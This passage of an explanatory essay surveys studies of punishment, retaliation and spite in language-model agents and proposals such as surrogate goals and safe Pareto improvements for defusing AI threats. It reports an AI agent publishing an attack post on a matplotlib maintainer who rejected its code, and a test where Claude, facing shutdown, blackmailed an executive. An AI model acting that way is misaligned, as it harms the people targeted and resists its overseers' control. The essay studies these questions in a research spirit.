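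The evolved rules also failed when conditions changed. Niranjani and colleagues altered the game so that the pot lost a quarter of the agents' contributions. Contributing now made the group poorer, but the rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.477 on a measure combining productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for groups that voted. These agents punished only because a rule required it, but a trained preference for punishing could cause the same problem.

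### Outrage on behalf of strangers

Developers first train language models to predict human writing, which is full of anger at injustice. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models punish unfairness as people do. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer who had 10 points could accept the division or give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game was anonymous and the players met only once, so punishing could not build a reputation.

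The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 artificial observers, which they made by giving personas to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for humans, and about 45 times as high for R1. If people punished 30 percent of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish more than 80 percent of the time.

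People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. The models punished about as readily after a 16–14 split as after a 20–10 split, and they mostly responded less to cost than people did. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

A language model has no use for points, so caring little about losing them may not make it good at committing to punish. A person who gives up 9 points loses something they could have spent, while a model only writes that it will give them up. The results may just mean that models apply a simple rule that any unfairness deserves punishment.

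Before deciding, the observers also rated how good or bad they felt. Those who felt worse tended to punish more, and this link was much stronger in o3-mini (a correlation of −0.73 between pleasantness and punishing) than in people (−0.19). When Liu and colleagues left out the ratings, both people and models punished less, so asking a model to report an emotion changes what it does next. This is weaker evidence that the model was angry. A language model builds each answer on the preceding text, so once it has reported strong displeasure at an unfair split, punishment is a natural way to continue.

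### Punishing those who contribute

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 draft, Teo had language models play the public goods game with punishment from the 16-city study. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. Each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.62 more units of punishment received in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 in the 7-billion model and 0.41 in the 14-billion model. The largest model punished low contributors slightly more, and the remaining two showed almost no pattern.

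Revenge cannot explain this. At every model size, the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. In the 1.5- and 14-billion versions, high contributors already received more punishment in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Spite is also doubtful, because a small model might simply write larger numbers beside larger contributions. This is a guess, but it would fit with the pattern reversing in the largest model.

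Punishment did not sustain contributions either. In Teo's human comparison data, the chance to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the models, it lowered them by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Punishment of high contributors can't be the only reason, because contributions did not rise even in the largest model, which mostly punished low contributors. Teo found that the models barely revised their play during the game, so the threat of punishment could do little to deter them.

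Teo treats the results on who was punished as provisional because they changed with the wording of the instructions. The software also counted any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about current systems.

### Free riders and generous enforcers

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let models choose between punishing and rewarding each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Before each round, each copy could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player or to give another player 1. The study compared older kinds of language model with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table shows some of the results, with human figures from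 an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
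| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The title is too sweeping. The two o1 models often gave little or nothing, but o3-mini at medium effort never did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also each come from a single run. It is fair to conclude that reasoning did not reliably make these models cooperate and sometimes led them to the selfish calculation of backward induction. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing 0 "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

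Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while humans did the reverse. With almost no punishment, Llama 3.3 reached the same level of cooperation as humans, though its players may have been willing to contribute without it.

The model o3-mini was tested in both this experiment and the one by Liu and colleagues. As an observer of an unfair split, it punished far more than people did, but in the public goods game it tended to choose rewards over punishment. These results don't contradict each other, because the observer could only punish or accept, had a persona and had just reported its feelings. But together they make it unlikely that o3-mini has a general preference for punishment.

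### Retaliation in repeated games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 38 games, among them a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in games of this kind, depending on what the other player had just done.

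| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the Gemini models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated after a defection, but a tit-for-tat player wouldn't either. A player shows a grudge only by continuing to defect after the other player has returned to cooperating, and the table doesn't separate such cases from others.

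This was also not the costly punishment that the commitment theory is about. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector earned 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting after a defection was therefore the better move in that round, whether or not the player wanted to punish.

The last round comes closer to testing whether models act against their own payoff. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not reason backward from the last round when deciding whether to cooperate. A similar test for vengefulness would let a model give up some of its own payoff to punish the other player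 in the final round.

These dispositions changed quickly from one version to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's models it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. The developer mattered more than reasoning ability, which is evidence against a general rule that better reasoning makes models selfish. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

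### Paying to pull a rival down

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) told eight models that they were being evaluated alongside another model. In one set of choices, a model could take 5 points and give the other 7, or take 4 and give the other 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose the second option, which gave them 1 point less and the other model 5 points less. They defended this as good for both sides. GPT-5 mini gave the plainer reason that the first option would leave it behind.

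Qwen3-30B went further, giving up 4 points to lower its opponent's score after learning that the opponent had made an aggressive choice. The prompt had described a competition, where finishing ahead might matter more than the number of points, so this may not have been retaliation at a loss. The experiment therefore shows that some models respond to relative scoring, but it doesn't show that training on relative scores made them spiteful.

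The researchers also asked the models to fill in questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it was "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it. But the questionnaire had asked about this kind of resentment, so its answer is very weak evidence of a preference.

### Imitation, instruction or preference?

A case outside the laboratory shows how hard it is to identify the cause of apparent revenge. Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

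Shambaugh investigated the agent's attack on him in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's anonymous operator said that nobody had told it to attack him, and shared its personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with instructions to push back when necessary and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had pretended to be an AI.

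Even if the agent acted alone, it may not have wanted to harm anyone. It may have imitated the angry posts many programmers have written after a rejection, or followed the instruction not to stand down. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the post pressure rather than vengeance. The agent lost nothing by attacking him, and it later posted an apology.

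A model's imitation of anger may extend beyond its words to its internal processing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains that training pushes models to act as a human-like character, so they may naturally develop machinery that emulates emotions.

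The researchers could strengthen or weaken these representations directly. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and had information that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, the model used blackmail in 22 percent of cases. Strengthening desperation raised this to 72 percent, and strengthening calm lowered it to zero. Moderate anger also increased blackmail. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the researchers changed the internal state and not just the words in the prompt. But blackmail is a threat made for gain, so the test doesn't show that anger makes the model punish at a loss to itself.

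The three explanations predict different behavior. If a model is following an instruction, it should stop punishing when someone removes the instruction. If it is imitating angry people, its punishment should depend heavily on its persona, the wording and whether the situation resembles one that makes people angry. If it has a stable preference to harm, it should punish across different games and descriptions, even when the target would never find out and the model has to sacrifice something it is otherwise trying to achieve. Giving up points in a game is a poor test of sacrifice, and a better test would make punishing reduce the model's chance of completing its assigned task.

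The experimental results so far are better explained by imitation and instruction than by a stable preference, since behaviour varied with the wording, the game and the model version. This is only partly reassuring, because Shambaugh suffered the same attack whatever caused it, and an imitated temper could still deter people who had learned to expect it. But a real preference would be harder to remove. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to outlast other features of a system, because agents generally try to preserve what they want. They also point out that developers will sometimes want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour, so counting how often a system punishes is not enough to tell whether it is spiteful.

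## Would a designed commitment inflict less harm than human anger?

Someone who wants a thief to suffer may go much further than is necessary to frighten off thieves. A designer who wants only to deter has no use for the extra suffering, so it is natural to expect that more rational agents would be less cruel. But the harm a threat does on average also depends on how often it fails:

expected harm = chance that the threat fails × harm done when it fails.

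Suppose, for illustration, that an angry person threatens revenge that would do 10 units of harm, and the threat fails to deter one time in ten. A designed agent threatens 1,000 units of harm, and its threat fails one time in a hundred. If both carry out their threats whenever they fail, the angry person does an average of 1 unit of harm per encounter and the designed agent does 10.

A rational designer may still prefer the harsher threat. Suppose the threatener loses 50 units from each offence, and another unit for every 10 units of harm they inflict as punishment. The table gives averages per encounter.

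| | Mild threat | Harsh threat |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if carried out | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the threat fails | 10% | 1% |
| Expected harm to the target | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss to the threatener | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 6.1 | 11.5 |

A designer who counts only the threatener's losses will choose the harsh threat, and one who counts both sides' losses will choose the mild one. If the threatener lost more than 110 units to each offence, the harsh threat would do less damage overall because it prevents so many offences. Severity may therefore be justified against very destructive offences, but rationality alone does not make an agent mild.

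Human anger has limits that a designed commitment may lack. Ben would pay at most 25 euros to hurt Ann, whereas a machine or a decision rule could carry out a punishment even if doing so ruined him. People's sense of what a wrongdoer deserves also restrains them. When Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson asked students to choose sentences that would deter, the students chose harsher ones than they thought the criminals deserved.

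### What a designer could leave out

Human vengeance is often out of proportion to the offence. Macé and colleagues mention belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment, and suggest that a tendency to punish that evolved as a deterrent may have generalised badly. A designer could set a maximum punishment for each offence.

A designer could also rule out revenge on people who merely belong to the offender's family or nation. Revenge of this kind made the feuds in Appalachia and the Amazon so deadly. But the designer would need some concern for those people. If a thief fears more for his brother than for himself, threatening the brother may deter him better, so a designer interested only in deterrence would have a reason to keep that threat.

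Mistaken punishments are harder to eliminate. Students in the 16-city experiment took revenge on people they only guessed had punished them, and a designer could require better evidence. But suppose the agent still mistakes innocent behaviour for an offence once in 1,000 encounters. On average, the harsh threat then adds one unit of harm per encounter, and the mild threat adds a hundredth of a unit. Fear of punishment can't prevent this harm, because the victims did nothing wrong.

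Finally, the agent need not enjoy its target's suffering, which could matter even before anyone carries out a threat. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, because the other side also loses, and finds winning more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less. An agent without spite therefore has more reason to settle.

### Threats that nobody has tested

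A sincere threat requires someone or something willing to do the harm if the threat fails. A designer can remove hatred and pleasure from a commitment to retaliate, but not this willingness. Someone who suffers 1,000 units of harm is just as badly off if the agent that inflicted it felt nothing.

A successful threat can also stay too severe because it is rarely carried out. The agents Macé and colleagues describe pose this danger, since they learn to answer one defection by defecting forever, a policy called a grim trigger. While nobody defects, they score exactly as well as milder agents would.

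The same thing happens to a lesser degree when threats fail only occasionally. If an agent's threat fails once in 10,000 encounters and its developer observes 1,000 of them, the developer has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing what the agent does after a failure. The better the threat works, the longer an excessive punishment can go unnoticed. Small quarrels at least test people's tempers often, although they may not reveal much about how someone would behave in a war.

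Macé and colleagues suggest that developers search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them. This would help, but developers would have to imagine the right situations.

### Letting someone else enforce the agreement

Ben threatened to let the lane fall apart because he had no other way to make Ann pay. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) lists several familiar ways to limit what people can do later: contracts with penalties, bonds that people forfeit if they break an agreement, money held in escrow, and platforms that impose rules on both sides. If Ann deposits her 200 euros with a bank at the start of the year, the bank can pay her share of the repairs even if she changes her mind. The lane then stays open without Ben needing a temper or a vengeful manager.

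Having a third party enforce an agreement, with deposits paid beforehand, seems the best solution where it is available. But both sides have to trust the enforcer, and the enforcer has to be able to tell who broke the agreement. A thief or an extortionist is unlikely to pay a deposit, so dealing with them requires something like a police force, which can act without their consent. States at war have no such authority above them, and powerful AI systems might not either.

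### Commitments that depend on each other

Two agents would not need an enforcer if each could check the other's commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an agent that will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. If both adopt this strategy, both cooperate, and neither can gain by secretly planning to cheat.

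But two sides can commit themselves to incompatible demands before either learns of the other's commitment, as Ann and Ben could over the lane. In the Center's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If either promised to back down when the demands were incompatible, an opponent who saw that promise could exploit it by demanding more. A conditional commitment therefore helps most when both sides want the same agreement and only fear being cheated. When they disagree about who should get what, they need some way to make the disagreement less harmful.

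### Giving threats a harmless target

Tobias Baumann proposed one way to do this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent adds a meaningless "surrogate goal" to the things it cares about. Baumann hopes that threateners will then target this "honeypot" instead of what the agent originally valued.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 as before, but Bob loses nothing.

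Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $5,000 and Alice's threat fails one time in ten. Bob's expected loss from the advertisements is then $500, and the surrogate goal reduces that loss to zero without changing how often the threat fails. The surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from extortion, because Alice still gets the market nine times out of ten.

The proposal has several requirements:

- Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Otherwise she will threaten the advertisements.
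- She needs a reason to switch. If both threats work equally well she has none, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.
- The agent has to care about the two outcomes to the right degree. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. If the agent cares too little about burned money, Alice will keep threatening the advertisements, and if it cares too much, she can extort more from Bob than before.

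Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to ordinary threats and threats to burn money in the same way. They used 101 stories, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to.

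Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A method with three separate steps did much better. The model first checked whether a story contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten story with no mention of surrogate goals. The last step was kept separate because the model might give in less readily if the prompt revealed that the threat was harmless. Further training on example answers matched the responses to ordinary threats slightly better, but had more side effects. In 1,216 other stories, where money might burn without anyone threatening it, the trained models' choices shifted by about 9 percentage points, compared with at most about 5 for the three-step method.

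These results are encouraging for older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing, and the researchers wrote the threats. So the experiment doesn't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so to accept it they don't need to agree on what would have happened or what would be fair.

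*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default the countries back their decisions with armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries could instead instruct their commissions to send a political leader without an army. If both leaders demand the desert, nobody gets hurt. But the commissions have to treat this harmless clash as if it were as bad as the war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

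| Decision | With armies | With leaders, as the commissions must value it | With leaders, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should decide as they would have with armies. Each country gets what it would have got anyway, except that a clash now gives both 1 instead of −3. If the commissions knew only the actual results, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have won it would get 1 instead of 2.

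If each country demands the desert one time in four, they would fight in one dispute out of 16 by default, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument doesn't depend on these odds. It assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because people who know that a clash is harmless may find it hard to fear the clash as they would a war.

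The instructions must also be public and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against Aliceland's leader and take the desert. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a 2025 paper, studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments people can verify afterwards.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments could replace destruction. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a crash leaves each of them 9 units worse off, while swerving together leaves each 3 units better off. They could first write their choices on paper. If both write "dare", they both swerve in reality and each pays 12 units to an outsider. This leaves them as badly off as a crash would, so they have the same reason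 as before not to dare. The outsider buys the right to this payment beforehand, and the drivers keep what the outsider paid.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested various kinds of agreement on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size. Allowing players to pay each other made safe improvements possible much more often, but made it harder to agree on which one to use. The method assumes players can make any payment without loss, which is more realistic for a trade dispute than for a war over survival.

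### Why would anyone agree to this?

When several safe improvements are available, the two sides may prefer different ones. Each may also worry that offering a compromise will make it look weak. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses both problems with programs that can read each other's code.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between Ann and Ben. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' scheme, each assistant keeps its original demand but adds a way to renegotiate. The assistants check whether their demands would clash. If so, each lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose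 one that is on both lists, such as the third slot. If the lists have nothing in common, the assistants return to their original demands.

Ann loses nothing by being willing to accept 1, since that is the least she could get from any efficient agreement, and her program accepts it only when the alternative is worse. It doesn't offer Ben more than 1 in return, so he has no reason to become more stubborn. Under the paper's assumptions, each player is guaranteed, as the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises it, "no less than their least preferred trade outcome". This rules out the worst result, but the third slot gives them only 2 units together, while either of the others would give them 4.

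These assumptions are strong. The programs have to read each other's code exactly, and the players have to know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and be certain that nobody will punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention rough equivalents that exist or could exist today, including smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions automatically) and climate bills that bind one country only if other countries pass similar bills.

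In its current research agenda, the Center tries to relax these assumptions. It expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further harm.

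The agenda also raises a problem like the one insurers face when insured people take more risks. If a clash becomes less harmful, both sides may demand more and clash more often. An agreement that cuts the harm of each clash to a tenth increases total harm if clashes become more than ten times as common. Agents may therefore take part only if the agreement doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and the Center regards how they would check this as an open question.

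### Can others exploit an agent that isn't vengeful?

A developer who removes vengefulness from an AI system might leave it defenceless. Ao and Wu's model shows how this could happen to an agent that can only cooperate. People in their model play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents, and some are willing to cooperate if they expect the other person to. They can choose a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and others can see their choice.

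In Ao and Wu's numerical example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Without the moral AI, cooperation requires at least half of the population to be willing cooperators. With it, some cooperation is possible once they make up more than a sixth. But selfish people earn more by exploiting those who use the moral AI, so the share of willing cooperators falls to a sixth, and nobody uses the AI any more.

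The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one possible outcome, everyone chooses the moral AI and would avoid anyone who didn't, so even selfish people cooperate and everyone earns 3. Ao and Wu find other possible outcomes in which selfish people still do better. Refusing to deal with someone also doesn't protect against a thief or an invader.

However, Ao and Wu's moral AI not only lacks vengefulness but also can't defect, even against someone exploiting it. An agent with no desire to harm could still stop cooperating, call on an enforcer or punish when punishing serves a purpose. Also, other agents often won't know how spiteful an AI is, and Macé and colleagues add that some may have committed to their demands beforehand. They also expect efforts to reduce spite to matter most when an AI has already failed to adopt human goals. People would then have less reason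 to mind if others got better deals at the AI's expense.

This reply is fairly convincing for agents that others can't read. If agents can read each other fully, vengefulness may be useful, but they can then also use conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements. The Center argues that these leave each side's demands, and so its bargaining power, unchanged. The worry is most serious when agents can read each other only partly. After years as neighbours, Ann may know that Ben never takes revenge, yet have no way to check what he has told his manager to do about the lane. Ben would then have to accept some risk of exploitation or keep some real willingness to do harm.
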